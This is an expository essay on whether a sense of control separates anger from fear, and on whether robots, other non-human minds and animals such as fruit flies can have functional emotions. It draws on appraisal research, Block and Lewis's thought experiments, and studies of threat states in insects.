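In Lerner's experiments, anger made people more confident, which is the reverse of the simple claim that a sense of control makes people angry. The results support a link between anger and a sense of control, but they also give us a reason to distrust people's memories of their emotions. If someone recalls being angry and feeling able to do something about it, the anger may have produced the confidence.

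Anger seems to affect other appraisals too. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism* (Small, Lerner and Fischhoff) reports that priming people to feel angry about the September 11 attacks led them to suggest more causes for the attacks than priming them to feel sad. So when angry people remember that somebody was to blame, their anger may also have partly caused that judgement.

A third possibility is that the appraisal is part of the emotion, so that thinking someone has treated you unfairly is part of being angry. Some theorists claim no more than that. Roseman, Spindel and Jose pointed out in 1990 that several researchers, including Smith and Ellsworth, had linked appraisals to emotions without necessarily claiming that one caused the other. On this view, the finding that angry people think they have been wronged describes the experience of anger without showing what caused it.

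In *Flavors of Appraisal Theories of Emotion*, Moors explains why it is hard to test whether appraisals cause emotions. Researchers can't observe an appraisal directly, so they have to infer it from evidence such as questionnaire answers or facial muscle activity. Most appraisal theorists also accept that emotions can have other causes, such as direct stimulation of the brain, so finding an angry person who hadn't made the expected appraisal wouldn't refute their theories. Moors thinks it is more productive to test particular links, such as the one between a blocked goal and a frown.

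One of the mechanisms that Moors describes resembles half of the simple claim. When something goes against your goals, you first have a general inclination to undo it. If you appraise your control as high, that inclination becomes more specific, such as an inclination to dominate the other person. Moors adds that in some versions of the theory, the early effects of an appraisal feed back into the next appraisal. Influence would then run in both directions, from appraised control to anger and from anger to appraised control. For example, you might query a garage bill with only a faint hope of getting it reduced, grow angry as you argue, and end up sure that the mechanic will back down.

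Such a loop could solve a problem with the simple claim, which implies that a chance close to the threshold should leave you halfway between anger and fear. If anger raises your estimate of your chance and fear lowers it, a small initial difference could grow until you were clearly angry or clearly afraid. None of these studies tracked a single dispute closely enough to see whether that happens. To find out, researchers would need to measure people's expectations before and after they become angry.

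### Strength, attractiveness and proneness to anger

Physical strength avoids part of this problem, because getting angry doesn't make anyone's muscles bigger. Strength also helps people win fights. If anger depends on what a person can win, stronger people should get angry more easily.

Sell, Tooby and Cosmides tested this prediction in *Formidability and the logic of human anger* (2009). According to Pacific Standard's *Putin's Pecs*, they measured university students' upper-body strength on weight-lifting machines. The students also reported how easily they became angry, whether they had been in fights, and how they felt about using force in personal and political disputes.

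*Explaining the sex difference in depression with a unified bargaining model* summarises findings that stronger men were more prone to anger and had fought more. They also felt entitled to more, reported winning more of their conflicts, and had more faith in both personal and political aggression. Among women, strength predicted none of these, while physical attractiveness predicted all of them except a history of fighting.

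The recalibration theory predicts both patterns, because men's strength and women's attractiveness would both have given them bargaining power over evolutionary history. But the women's results support the simple claim only in its broader sense, since attractiveness does not make a woman more likely to overpower a thief.

The result for men extends beyond American students. The same summary describes a study in which the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, rated one another's anger. Stronger people were rated as angrier, and people rated as angrier were also rated as more physically violent, among both men and women. Ratings by others are useful because a strong student might simply be more willing to admit to a temper. According to *Strength is negatively associated with depression*, a range of studies in Western and non-Western samples have found that people who are stronger, or physically formidable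 in other ways, are angrier.

Strength could lead to anger in two ways. Pacific Standard quotes the researchers as saying that strong people's anger is more likely to succeed, and that strong people expect others to put more weight on their welfare. The second affects what strong people count as a violation, regardless of their odds of winning. If a strong man and a weak man both wait ten minutes for a friend, the strong man may be angrier because he expected the friend to be on time, whatever he thinks would happen if they argued. A correlation between strength and a quick temper can't distinguish these explanations.

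The direction of cause is also not entirely certain. A single outburst doesn't build muscle, but someone who has been quarrelsome since childhood may have taken up weights to win fights. Strong boys may also have learned that losing their temper works. In that case, anger would still come from success, but from a person's own past success rather than from an estimate of the present situation or from his ancestors' success.

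The findings on war suggest that any estimate of the odds must be crude. The Center for Evolutionary Psychology notes that stronger men were more in favour of military force, although their own strength makes no difference to who wins a war. Its researchers think the anger system evolved in a world where a man's own strength would have mattered. Alternatively, men who have gained from using force may trust it everywhere. In either case, these men were not working out the odds of the conflict in question.

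None of this shows that weaker people are afraid in situations where stronger people are angry. The closest evidence concerns *neuroticism*, a personality trait marked by frequent unpleasant emotions. *Strength is negatively associated with depression* cites Kerry and Murray, who found that weaker people in Western samples were more neurotic and suggested that weaker people have more to gain from watching for threats. That fits the claim about fear, but questionnaires on neuroticism often include irritability, which should be higher in strong people if the claim about anger is right. Weaker people are also more likely to be depressed, so a study comparing fear in strong and weak people would have to control for how bad they felt in general.

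### The anger of the powerless

Powerless people are often angry, which is the most obvious objection to the simple claim that control separates anger from fear. Roseman quotes a research participant who had been abandoned as a child and was angry that the man responsible would not admit it. The participant wrote "I feel like I have no control" and wanted to break things and make the man suffer. The participant may have meant control over the anger itself, but had no evident way to make the man take responsibility, and the account mentions no fear of him.

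Roseman answers that believing somebody *should not* have done something can create a primitive or temporary sense that you ought to be able to do something about it, even if you can't. He adds that many people believe, often without realising it, that the world is just and wrongs will therefore eventually be put right. Both suggestions are plausible, but like the broad notion of bargaining power, they make the claim much harder to refute.

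The evidence from history is less direct. According to data that Roseman cites for the *J-curve theory* of revolutions, people are most likely to protest and riot when their situation has been improving and then gets worse, not when oppression is most intense. He suggests that the improvement showed people that change was possible. That would fit the simple claim, but the improvement would also have raised their expectations, so the same treatment would seem a greater offence. As with strength, the effect could come from higher expectations rather than better odds.

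If power does matter, people who have none do not necessarily feel fear instead of anger. Roseman cites the psychologists Wortman and Brehm, who concluded that people who expect to have some control tend to respond to uncontrollable outcomes with something like anger, while those who don't tend to become helpless, in a way that resembles depression. Ellsworth and Smith's figures suggest that resignation is another alternative to fear. Students who recalled somebody else being responsible or in control were both angrier and more resigned (4.00 against 2.86 for resignation).

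Differences in how people show anger may exaggerate the effect of power. Roseman describes a 1998 study of teasing in a student fraternity, in which the more powerful members showed more anger on their faces. The less powerful members may have been just as angry but thought it wise not to show it.

### Changing only the odds

The best test would keep the offence the same and change only the victim's chance of doing something about it. None of the studies above did this, and neither did the experiments with the payphone and the spoiled lunch, which did not vary the victim's strength or chance of success. In their Brazilian versions, Righi and Silva Júnior also measured three antagonistic personality traits, but only narcissism showed any sign of affecting how much people's anger changed.

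In 1993, Smith and Lazarus came a little closer by changing the situation partway through an experiment. They asked people to imagine themselves in a story designed to make them angry or sad, then continued the story in one of several ways, each meant to produce the appraisals for a particular emotion. The results fit the predictions well for anger, guilt and fear, but less well for sadness. But because a whole set of appraisals changed at once, we can't tell which of them made the difference, and the people were only imagining the events.

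In a set of studies published in 2000, Diane Mackie, Thierry Devos and Eliot Smith measured or manipulated how much support people thought their own group had. Those who saw their group as strong were angrier with the opposing group and more inclined to act against it. This is some of the best evidence that strength produces anger. But wide support can also convince people that they are in the right, so it may change how they judge the offence as well as their chances of winning.

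A bargaining game could separate these. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, neither gets anything. People get angry at low offers and often reject them. In the ordinary game a rejection always takes effect, but an experimenter could use a computer to determine whether it does. After receiving an offer of $1 out of $10, half the players would learn that a rejection had a 90 per cent chance of taking effect, and the other half that it had a 10 per cent chance. The player who made the offer must not know about this, because taking advantage of someone who can't retaliate would be a worse offence.

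The experimenter should vary danger separately by letting the person who made the offer send half the players in each group an unpleasant blast of noise, whatever those players decided. Before choosing, all the players would rate their anger, their fear and how likely they thought they were to get their way. It would also help to record whether they tried to punish the other player or avoid a second game with him, because the ratings alone might only reflect how people think a powerless person ought to feel.

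If the simple claim is right, players with a 10 per cent chance of winning will be less angry and more afraid than those with a 90 per cent chance, even when there is no noise. If anger depends on the odds and fear on the expected harm, poor odds should reduce anger, but only the noise should cause much fear. If players are equally angry whatever their odds, the chance of winning affects what people do about an insult but not whether it angers them.

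The effects might be small, because researchers can't ethically do much to volunteers. *Volition and control in law and in brain science* mentions humiliation, unequal payments and impossible tasks as the usual ways of provoking anger in the laboratory, and suggests that ethical concerns discourage researchers from making people truly angry. A mean offer or a loud noise is much less serious than a thief with a knife, so a weak effect in the game would not rule out a strong one during a real robbery.

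## The argument from function to emotion in non-human minds

Imagine a robot that guards a storeroom. If a child tries to push past, the robot blocks the doorway and sounds a siren. If a large man with a crowbar tries, it backs away and locks itself in a cupboard. Someone who accepts a functional account could argue that the robot was angry with the child and afraid of the man. The argument has four steps:

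1. What makes a state anger or fear is its functional role, meaning what typically causes it, what it does and what it is for.
2. States in different materials can have the same role, a possibility that philosophers call *multiple realisability*.
3. Some non-human system has a state with the role of anger or fear.
4. So that system has that emotion.

The conclusion follows only if step 1 means that being in a state with the right functional role is enough for having the emotion. Adolphs and Andler present their functionalism as a method for studying emotions and decline to say what emotions "really are", but they believe that robots could in principle have them. If we identify fear by its causes and effects, a robot in a state with those causes and effects would count as afraid. That classification would be wrong if fear also requires something the method leaves out.

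Step 3 is a question of fact, and the answer may differ between a dog, a robot and a language model. A convincing display doesn't settle it. *Can machines have emotions?* (Vaidya, 2024) discusses a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block, which converses by looking up replies that programmers wrote in advance for every turn a conversation might take. It could answer an insult with a furious letter. But each reply would come from a separate entry, and insults wouldn't cause any single state that explained all the angry replies, so the machine would have no state that plays the role of anger.

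### Does an emotion have to be felt?

If anger is a feeling, step 1 is false, because a state could do everything anger does without being anger. William James thought that anger is a feeling, and according to *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence*, Sigmund Freud also held that emotion can only be conscious.

The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux and the philosopher Richard Brown defend a modern version of this view. They distinguish the brain circuits that detect threats and organise defence from the cortical network that, in their theory, produces conscious experience. The commentary *The Affective Core of the Self* explains that they count an experience as an emotion only if it includes an abstract representation of oneself. On this view, a threatened rat has an active "defensive survival circuit" but not fear.

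*Transcutaneous Auricular Vagus Nerve Stimulation to Improve Emotional State* summarises LeDoux's later account with the example of a snake near your feet. You use general knowledge to recognise the snake and know that snakes can be dangerous, so you are aware of danger but not yet afraid. Fear begins when memories of your own life make you aware of yourself as well, and you realise that the snake could hurt *you*.

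LeDoux has a practical reason for insisting on this. In The Transmitter's discussion, he complains that years of research on freezing and avoidance in animals have failed to produce effective new treatments for emotional disorders. People go to a therapist because they feel bad, and a drug that changes what a rat does may not change how a person feels. Someone can accept this argument and still think that rats have feelings. LeDoux (2015) explains that he studied threat detection separately so that he could make progress without deciding what animals feel.

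Much of this dispute is about the word "fear". LeDoux and Adolphs agree that a rat has internal states that respond to threats and organise its defence. If we reserve "fear" for conscious experience, the argument's conclusion changes from "the rat is afraid" to "the rat is in a state that does what fear does", but our predictions about the rat stay the same. The Transmitter points out that researchers are less strict about memory. They say a baby recognises a picture if it looks longer at a new one, without first asking what remembering is like for the baby. LeDoux's caution is still useful, because people who hear that a rat is afraid usually imagine it feels something.

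LeDoux's requirement of self-representation is more questionable. *The Affective Core of the Self* objects that it goes too far, citing decades of work in which Jaak Panksepp found similar emotional circuits in all mammals. That evidence won't persuade LeDoux, who denies that those circuits produce the feeling. A second problem is that representing one's own states is also something a mind does, with causes and effects. *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human* asks why it shouldn't count as another part of cognition. If it does, LeDoux has added self-representation to the functional role of fear, and a machine with a suitable model of itself might be able to fill that role.

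### Emotions that nobody notices

A single clear case of unfelt emotion would refute the view that emotions must be felt. The psychologists Piotr Winkielman and Kent Berridge think the experiment that The Transmitter cites provides one. Thirsty people who were shown faces without noticing them poured and drank more after happy faces than after angry ones, but reported no difference in how they felt.

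The experiment is suggestive, but it concerns a general inclination towards or away from something, which is much less than anger or fear. People may also have had faint feelings that they failed to report. James could also reply that the faces set off an unconscious process that normally causes an emotion but did not here. *Subliminal Affect Valence Words Change Conscious Mood Potency but Not Valence* describes several theorists who hold this view, and calls the existence of unconscious emotion controversial. It reports that words people could not consciously see affected their mood, but not how pleasant it was.

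Adolphs and Andler's approach doesn't depend on there being unfelt emotions. They compare it to research on vision, which has made much progress without explaining what it is like to see red, though they concede that feeling seems more central to emotion than to vision. In their reply to critics, they suggest that some creatures may have emotions without consciousness, and that others may need to be conscious to have emotions. But step 1 requires that feelings be inessential to emotion, and a method that sets feelings aside can't show that they are.

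### Anger as a judgement

Suppose your sister sold your bicycle without asking. You are furious, but you have a job interview in ten minutes, so you breathe slowly until your pulse drops and you feel calm. You still think she wronged you and intend to confront her tonight.

Vaidya argues that you are still angry, even though you have changed how your anger feels and what your body is doing. Nothing can lose an essential feature and remain what it was, so neither the feeling nor the bodily state can be essential to anger. The judgement that she wronged you remains, and Vaidya takes anger to be essentially that judgement.

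One could object that you went through a series of different angers as you calmed down, each with its own feeling and pulse. Vaidya replies that this produces far too many kinds of anger, because you would have a new kind whenever your pulse fell by one beat, even if you noticed no difference. One could also object that some faint angry feeling must remain. Vaidya thinks that people with enough training in meditation or breathing can remove the feeling completely and still have a reason to act on their anger later.

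The example isn't enough to refute the argument Vaidya is targeting. That argument includes the premise that anything with emotions must have the *capacity* to feel, and you keep that capacity throughout your breathing exercise. You might be angry at a moment when you feel nothing, but it wouldn't follow that a machine that had never felt anything could be angry.

The judgement isn't enough for anger either. You may still believe that a schoolfriend wronged you thirty years ago, but if you no longer dwell on it or want to do anything about it, you aren't angry any more. Your judgement about your sister differs because it still affects your plans for the evening. This suggests that a judgement is anger only while it has the right effects, which supports a functional account better than Vaidya's.

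Functional accounts also deal better with fears that people know are unreasonable. Vaidya says that someone who is terrified on a bridge she judges to be safe has the feelings typical of fear but isn't afraid. Yet she grips the rail, can think of nothing but the drop and won't take another step, so she shows all the effects of fear and lacks only the judgement that she is in danger.

Vaidya's proposal explains how something might be angry without feeling anything, using Block's distinction between two kinds of consciousness. Information is *access-conscious* if a system can use it in reasoning, speech and the control of action. A state is *phenomenally conscious* if there is something it is like to be in it. A self-driving car may represent a pedestrian as a probability and brake in response, though presumably there is nothing it is like to be the car. Vaidya thinks a machine with general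 intelligence would have access consciousness and could therefore judge that somebody had wronged it.

### The madman and the Martian

In 1980 the philosopher David Lewis invented two characters to test whether pain depends on its role or on its *realiser*, the physical state that plays the role in us. The madman is a human whose brain sometimes goes into the state that is pain in other people. This state turns his thoughts to mathematics and makes him snap his fingers, and he has no wish to stop it. The Martian's brain is nothing like ours. When you pinch him, cavities in his feet inflate, which makes him try to get away from you. Lewis thought both could be in pain.

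We can replace pain with anger in the cases of the Martian and the madman. When somebody grabs the Martian's bag, his feet inflate, and he shouts and pulls until he gets the bag back. His inflating feet would be an odd reason to deny that he is angry. When the madman exercises, he goes into the brain state that other people are in when they are angry. But he doesn't think that anyone has wronged him, and all he wants to do is long division. It is hard to see why we should call him angry.

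The madman is more convincing as a case of pain because to have pain is to feel it. As Lewis (1983) insists in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, "Pain is a feeling". We can imagine the madman in agony as he does his sums. Scientific American's *How Could We Recognize Pain in an Octopus?* describes a similar man, Wally Wallace, who laughs and jokes but says he is in constant excruciating pain. He might be telling the truth. If he said instead that he was in a constant rage, but at nobody and with no inclination to do anything about it, we might wonder whether he knew what "rage" meant. A defender of James could still insist that he has the feeling of rage without its usual causes and effects. But the role seems to matter more to anger than to pain, which supports step 1.

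To include both characters, Lewis proposed that someone is in pain if he is in the state that plays the role of pain in the appropriate population. He gave four considerations for choosing that population. Alward (2004), in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain*, shows that they don't always pick one out. If a Martian is also mad, so that his inflated feet make him do sums, three populations get two points each:

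| Population | It is the human population | He belongs to it | He is typical of it | It is a natural kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Martians | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mad Martians | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Changing the weights doesn't solve the problem. An intelligent robot is typical of robots with the same design, but they aren't a natural kind. To compare it with them instead of with humans, we have to give being typical more weight than being human. But suppose the human madman's brain state has the same effects in most related species as it has in him. To compare him with humans instead of with that wider group, we need the opposite weighting.

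Eric Schwitzgebel raises another problem in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011). On Lewis's account, whether the madman is in pain depends on what his brain state does in most other people, so killing enough of them could change whether he is in pain without anyone touching him. A functional account of anger can avoid all these difficulties by denying that the madman is angry.

Accounts that rely on history have a similarly odd consequence. Adolphs and Andler say that if a molecule-for-molecule copy of you came into existence by accident, it would have no emotions, at least until it had interacted with the world for a while. It would pull its bag back from a thief as you would, but nothing in its past would determine what that reaction was for. In a published comment, Scarantino objects that this conflicts with inferring emotions from current behaviour. If we can infer emotions from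 what creatures do now, the copy has them, and if only history matters, we can't learn what functions the copy's states have by watching it.

They reply that what an emotion does now is normally good evidence of its history, and that without a history we couldn't distinguish a working emotion from a faulty one. A laboratory rat that freezes at a tone gains nothing by freezing, but we can still say what its fear is for, because fear protected rats in the wild. This is a good reason to use history when explaining mistakes, but not to deny that the copy is angry, since anyone who tried to rob it would have to treat it just as they would treat you. Dogs and robots have histories, so the argument about them doesn't depend on whether an emotion requires one.

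### Does emotion need a living body?

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block illustrates step 2 with a machine that sells Coke for ten cents. If you put in a nickel, you get nothing, but the machine changes state. In that new state, another nickel gets you a Coke, and a dime gets you a Coke and a nickel in change. An engineer could build the machine from levers or microchips. Either way, the state counts as "five cents so far" because of how it affects what the machine does with the next coin.

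Some theorists doubt that emotions are functional packages of behaviour. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that feelings are how a brain registers the condition of a body it has to keep alive, for example by controlling its temperature and blood sugar. The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues that emotions are perceptions of bodily changes, and that fear represents danger because danger reliably causes the changes we perceive in fear. The Transmitter quotes a proponent of a broader framework, the Human Affectome, who says that emotions and related states exist to ensure an organism's viability. If emotions depend on a body in these ways, a computer with no body to maintain would have no basis for fear.

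A functionalist can accept that the body matters by including it in an emotion's functional role. A robot could have sensors for heat, strain and damage, and their signals could affect its attention and decisions as a pounding heart affects ours. Damasio and Prinz both allow that a brain can sometimes enter the state that a bodily change would have caused, even when the body has not changed. This suggests that the signal matters more than the body it comes from. In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, so that they would have to protect themselves and might develop something like feelings. Damasio's objection therefore applies mainly to machines that have nothing to protect.

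The simple claim already requires that a creature have something to protect. In the calculation about the dog and its bone, fear made sense only because the dog could lose something by fighting or by yielding. A chess program that loses a game and then starts another has lost nothing, so it fails step 3, whatever it is made of. The guard robot is a less clear case. A thief could crush it, but if its battery runs out, someone can recharge it a year later, which no one can do for a starved dog. If the robot's whole behaviour is organised around avoiding damage, it is unclear what more would make staying intact its own goal. A critic might object that the goal is only its designers', but an artificial heart is for pumping even though its designers chose that function.

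Another objection is that only living things have emotions, and that an artificial emotion is like a simulated storm, which doesn't wet the computer. That comparison fits a simulated dog guarding a simulated bone, but the guard robot blocks a real door. If anger is a way of organising behaviour, a robot can really have it, just as an artificial heart really pumps. If it is instead a feeling that only living tissue can produce, the storm comparison holds, and the disagreement is again about step 1.

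### How detailed does the role have to be?

Functionalists have a standard way to define a mental state by its role, named after the philosopher Frank Ramsey. They write down a theory of what the state does, then replace the mental words with variables. For the simple claim, the result might be:

Suppose a creature has two internal states, *X* and *Y*. Signs of a weak opponent cause *Y*, an intrusion causes *X* when *Y* is present, and *X* causes the creature to attack. The creature is angry if it is in *X*.

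The definition doesn't contain the words "angry" or "expects to win", so it isn't circular, but it is too easy to satisfy. Block illustrates this with a toy theory that defines pain as a state caused by skin damage that leads to an "ouch" and to worry, which wrinkles the brow. Anyone could build a machine with artificial skin, a movable brow, a recorded "ouch" and two states with the right causes and effects, and it wouldn't be in pain.

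In 1984, the neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg used imaginary vehicles to show how little machinery emotional-looking behaviour requires. *Emotions in Artificial Intelligence* (Borotschnig, 2025) cites them as minimal models of fear, aggression and attraction. One vehicle has a light sensor on each side at the front and a motor for each back wheel. The more light a sensor receives, the faster its motor turns. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, a lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the vehicle swerves right, away from the lamp. If the wires cross, the same lamp speeds up the right wheel, so the vehicle turns towards the lamp and hits it at speed.

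The vehicle would fit the simple claim if it had a switch that crossed its wires when the lamp was dim and uncrossed them when the lamp was bright. It would then attack dim lamps and flee from bright ones. If that behaviour is enough for anger and fear, then a machine simple enough for a child to build from toy parts could have both emotions.

The vehicle lacks most features of the anger and fear responses described in earlier sections. It stops reacting as soon as the lamp goes out. If a wall blocks its way to the dark, it keeps pushing, whereas a frightened rat would look for another way out. It also has no other activity to interrupt. Adolphs and Andler say that an antelope's fear of a lion interrupts its grazing, and they think that emotions typically persist, generalise to new situations and allow some variety of response. They call this *semiflexibility*. An emotion has a limited range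 of causes, which learning can extend, and produces a limited range of actions, whereas the vehicle's behaviour is closer to a reflex.

But if we keep adding requirements, we will eventually exclude everyone except ourselves. If anger needs adrenaline and lowered brows, the Martian can't be angry. Block calls a theory *liberal* if it credits things with minds they don't have, and *chauvinist* if it denies minds to things that have them. He doubts that functionalists can avoid both mistakes.

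Block's example of liberalism is the economy of Bolivia. A rich man might manipulate it until its credits, debits and growth rates affected one another in the same pattern as his own perceptions, thoughts and actions. If only the pattern matters, Bolivia has a mind, which Block thinks is absurd. His example of chauvinism is Martians who enjoy our films and read our scientific journals, but whose minds process information very differently. They might rely on memory where we rely on calculation. If having a mind requires processing information as humans do, these Martians don't have one.

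According to Block, specifying the inputs and outputs more carefully doesn't help much. If the outputs of anger are shouting and hitting, then a person so badly burned that she can communicate only by controlling her brain waves in Morse code doesn't count as angry, even though she may be furious. Block also rules out descriptions such as "punching the offending person", because functionalists are trying to explain the mind in non-mental terms, and punching somebody for an offence already involves mental states.

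A theory of anger can be less ambitious, because it doesn't have to explain perception, memory and desire as well. It can describe anger as a state that makes a creature try to stop someone who has intruded on what it controls. This description covers the Martian and the burned woman, and excludes Bolivia's balance of payments. But before we apply it to a robot, we have to decide whether the robot perceives intruders and tries to do anything. Block's problem therefore arises again in step 3, though in a form that experiments can address.

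We may not need a single level of detail. In his comment on Adolphs and Andler, Scarantino recommends separate theories for different parts of what we call emotion. One might cover intense, brief states that many species share, and another might cover milder, longer ones that depend on language. A dog could then feel the kind of anger involved in guarding a bone without being capable of the kind a person feels when a partner forgets their anniversary. Anyone who reports that an animal or a machine is angry should therefore say which role they mean.

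### From functional emotion to feeling

Suppose a system has a state that plays a demanding version of anger's functional role, including persistence, flexible action and something to lose. On a functional account, the system is angry. Concluding that it *feels* angry requires another premise connecting the role to feeling.

In his best-known thought experiment, Block imagines giving each of a billion people in China a radio and one simple rule, such as which button to press when a certain letter appears on a satellite and a certain signal arrives. Together they control an artificial body for an hour, just as your brain would. If someone snatched the body's bag, it would shout and pull back. Yet Block doubts that there would be anything it is like to be this system.

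The intuition is strong but not very reliable. Block admits that a lump of grey tissue is no more plausible as a source of feeling than a crowd with radios, but he says we know from our own case that brains can produce feelings. He adds that the system would wince because someone designed it to imitate us, so its wincing is weak evidence that it is in pain.

Scientific American discusses whether we should reach different conclusions about pain in an alien and a humanoid robot if both pull back an arm and screech when pricked with a needle. Block's argument gives us a reason to. Nobody designed the alien to resemble a person in pain, but the robot's designers may have added the screech for that purpose. For the same reason, an animal's reactions are better evidence of feeling than those of a machine that copies people. This only weakens the evidence from the robot's behaviour, and doesn't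 show that the robot feels nothing.

Lewis thinks a theory of what makes a state pain is already a theory of how it feels, so he sees no gap between role and feeling, at least for pain. People who have never tasted Vegemite, a salty yeast spread, don't know what it is like, and many philosophers conclude from this that a complete physical and functional theory would leave out some information. Lewis replies that a first taste gives you new abilities, such as recognising and imagining the flavour, but no new information.

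Even if Lewis is right about pain, his argument may not extend to anger. It depends on the idea that having a pain and feeling it are the same thing, and functionalists who believe in unfelt emotions deny that being angry and feeling angry are the same. The better their evidence that anger can occur without feeling, the less we can infer about a creature's feelings from its anger. To show that a creature feels its anger, they would need to identify what felt anger does that unfelt anger doesn't, and then look for that in the creature.

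Borotschnig describes a machine that would have emotions without feeling them. It stores an emotional label with each memory, compares its present situation with past ones, and combines the labels of similar memories with its current needs to choose an action. Borotschnig thinks the design is much too simple to be conscious, and calls such machines "affective zombies".

### From feeling to moral status

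A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Kicking a chair may wrong its owner, but not the chair. Philosophers such as Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer hold that the capacity to suffer or enjoy things gives a being this status. On that view, provoking the guard robot could wrong it only if its anger, or something else in its life, felt bad.

Borotschnig requires a being to be aware of its own emotional states, which is more than consciousness or emotion alone. This view is close to Singer's if awareness means only that the emotions feel like something. But if the being must reflect on its emotions, the requirement may exclude newborn babies, who can presumably be in distress without thinking about it.

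David Chalmers, a philosopher of consciousness, thinks Singer's condition is already too strict. He imagines an extreme version of the Vulcans in *Star Trek*, who are conscious and have plans but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. He argues that killing one for a trivial reason would be wrong. If he is right, a being could matter morally without being able to feel anger or fear.

Other views of moral status don't require feeling. Immanuel Kant based moral status on rational agency, the ability to act on principles and not just on impulse. The contemporary philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that a less demanding kind of agency, having preferences and acting on them, might be enough even in a being that feels nothing. If so, functional anger would be evidence of moral status, because a creature that persistently resists an intrusion seems to have preferences that others can frustrate.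 Locking the guard robot in its cupboard might then wrong it even if it felt nothing. The vehicle that charges at lamps would have a much weaker claim to moral status, since there is little reason to say that it prefers anything.

Some philosophers think moral status doesn't depend on emotion. David Gunkel and Mark Coeckelbergh argue that it depends less on a being's inner properties than on our relations with it, so a robot that has lived with a family for years might matter more than an identical one in a warehouse. Paul Taylor held that every living thing has a good of its own and therefore deserves respect, so an oak tree has moral status even though it never feels anger.

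## Attack, flight and lasting threat states in other animals

A mouse that bites an intruder and a fly that runs from a shadow behave as if they were angry or afraid, but so does a small vehicle with two light sensors and crossed wires. To show that the animals have states with the functional role of anger or fear, researchers need evidence that the behaviour comes from something more organised than a reflex. To support the simple claim, they also need evidence that the animal's chance of winning determines which state it enters. Experiments have found organised states in many species, including insects, but few experiments have varied the animal's chance of winning.

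### Four tests for an emotion-like state

*A Framework for Studying Emotions Across Phylogeny* (Anderson and Adolphs, 2014) describes four features to expect of emotions in any species. An emotion *persists* after its cause has gone. Your heart may pound for several minutes after a car has just missed you, whereas a knee-jerk reflex ends soon after the doctor's tap. An emotion also *scales* with the strength of its cause, and a stronger emotion can bring a different action. An octopus may camouflage itself from a distant threat but squirt ink and jet away if the threat comes closer.

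Emotions have *valence*, meaning they are positive or negative and incline a creature to approach or avoid something. Anderson and Adolphs connect this with Darwin's observation that opposite emotions tend to have opposite expressions. A male fruit fly raises both wings to threaten a rival, but stretches one out sideways to sing to a female. Finally, emotions *generalise*. Many different events can cause the same emotion, which can then change how the creature responds to things unrelated to its cause. After researchers shook honeybees vigorously, the bees were more likely to react to an ambiguous smell as if it meant something bad.

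Some behaviour fails these tests. Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, describes escape circuits in crayfish and squid in which one or a few neurons trigger the whole movement. The response is all-or-nothing, brief, and caused by only a narrow range of stimuli. Courtship displays in birds fall between reflexes and emotions, because they persist but tend not to vary in strength. Adolphs now thinks that reflexes have valence too, so avoiding something is weak evidence of an emotion. He suspects that the exact border between reflexes and emotions may be more a matter of convention than of discovery.

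All four features belong to emotions in general, so an enraged animal and a terrified one would both pass. Anderson and Adolphs intended this, since they ask whether a fly has a central state of the same general type as our emotions, not whether it has fear. Passing the tests is therefore evidence of an organised state, but we can't tell from it which emotion the state resembles or what determined it.

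### Flies and crayfish after a threat

Gibson and colleagues (2015), in *Behavioral responses to a repetitive visual threat stimulus express a persistent state*, applied the tests to fruit flies. They put flies in an enclosed arena and repeatedly passed a shadow overhead, like a flying predator's. As the shadows continued, the flies walked faster, hopped more, and occasionally froze. Shadows also drove feeding flies off their food. The flies did not return immediately when the shadows stopped, and they stayed away longer after more shadows.

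The flies' delay in returning to their food is the most informative result, because a reflex would have ended with the shadow and a hungry fly could then have gone back to its meal. Gibson and colleagues described the flies' behaviour mathematically by assuming an internal state that rises with each shadow and drains away over time, like water in a leaky bucket.

Suppose each shadow adds 1 to the bucket, and half the contents drain away before the next shadow. The level is 1 after one shadow, 1.5 after two, 1.75 after three and about 1.88 after four, and it never goes above 2. If a fly returns to its food when the level drops to 0.25, it returns two intervals after a single shadow and almost three intervals after the last of four. These invented numbers illustrate how a single quantity can explain both why the flies speed up and why they stay away longer.

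It is a very simple kind of state. An engineer could give Braitenberg's vehicle a component that charged up in bright light and drained slowly, and the vehicle would keep fleeing after the lamp went out. The flies also gave up a meal, which the vehicle can't do, so their state affected more than their speed. Still, the four tests are easy to pass. *Animal emotion* notes that, in general, researchers who define emotion by features chosen in advance can reach different conclusions about which animals have emotions, depending on the features they choose.

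In the leaky bucket model, a stronger effect also lasts longer, because a fuller bucket takes longer to drain. *Examining affective structure in chickens* points out that this may not hold for every unpleasant event, since some might have mild but lasting effects and others strong but brief ones. If so, an animal would need more than one quantity to keep track of what had happened to it.

Anxious mice in an open arena tend to stay close to the walls, and more recent work has used the same test on flies. Lueningschroer-Wang, Derksen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila*, placed male flies singly in round arenas a centimetre across and tracked each one for ten minutes. After a few taps, the flies stayed closer to the wall, but half an hour later they had returned to normal. Flies that had eaten diazepam, a drug that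 reduces anxiety in people, stayed near the wall less than flies that had eaten only sugar.

But hunger, isolation, lost sleep and rejection by females also made flies keep to the wall. A starving fly isn't necessarily frightened, so wall-following seems to reflect whether things are going badly for the fly. Lueningschroer-Wang and colleagues interpret it roughly this way, as a measure of valence, and treat distance walked as a measure of arousal. Some wall-following may also be ordinary exploration of the arena's edge.

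The chemical evidence is less consistent than the behavioural evidence. When the team increased a protein that clears away the neurotransmitter serotonin, flies kept less to the wall, as in an earlier study. Reducing the protein had the same effect, which contradicted that study.

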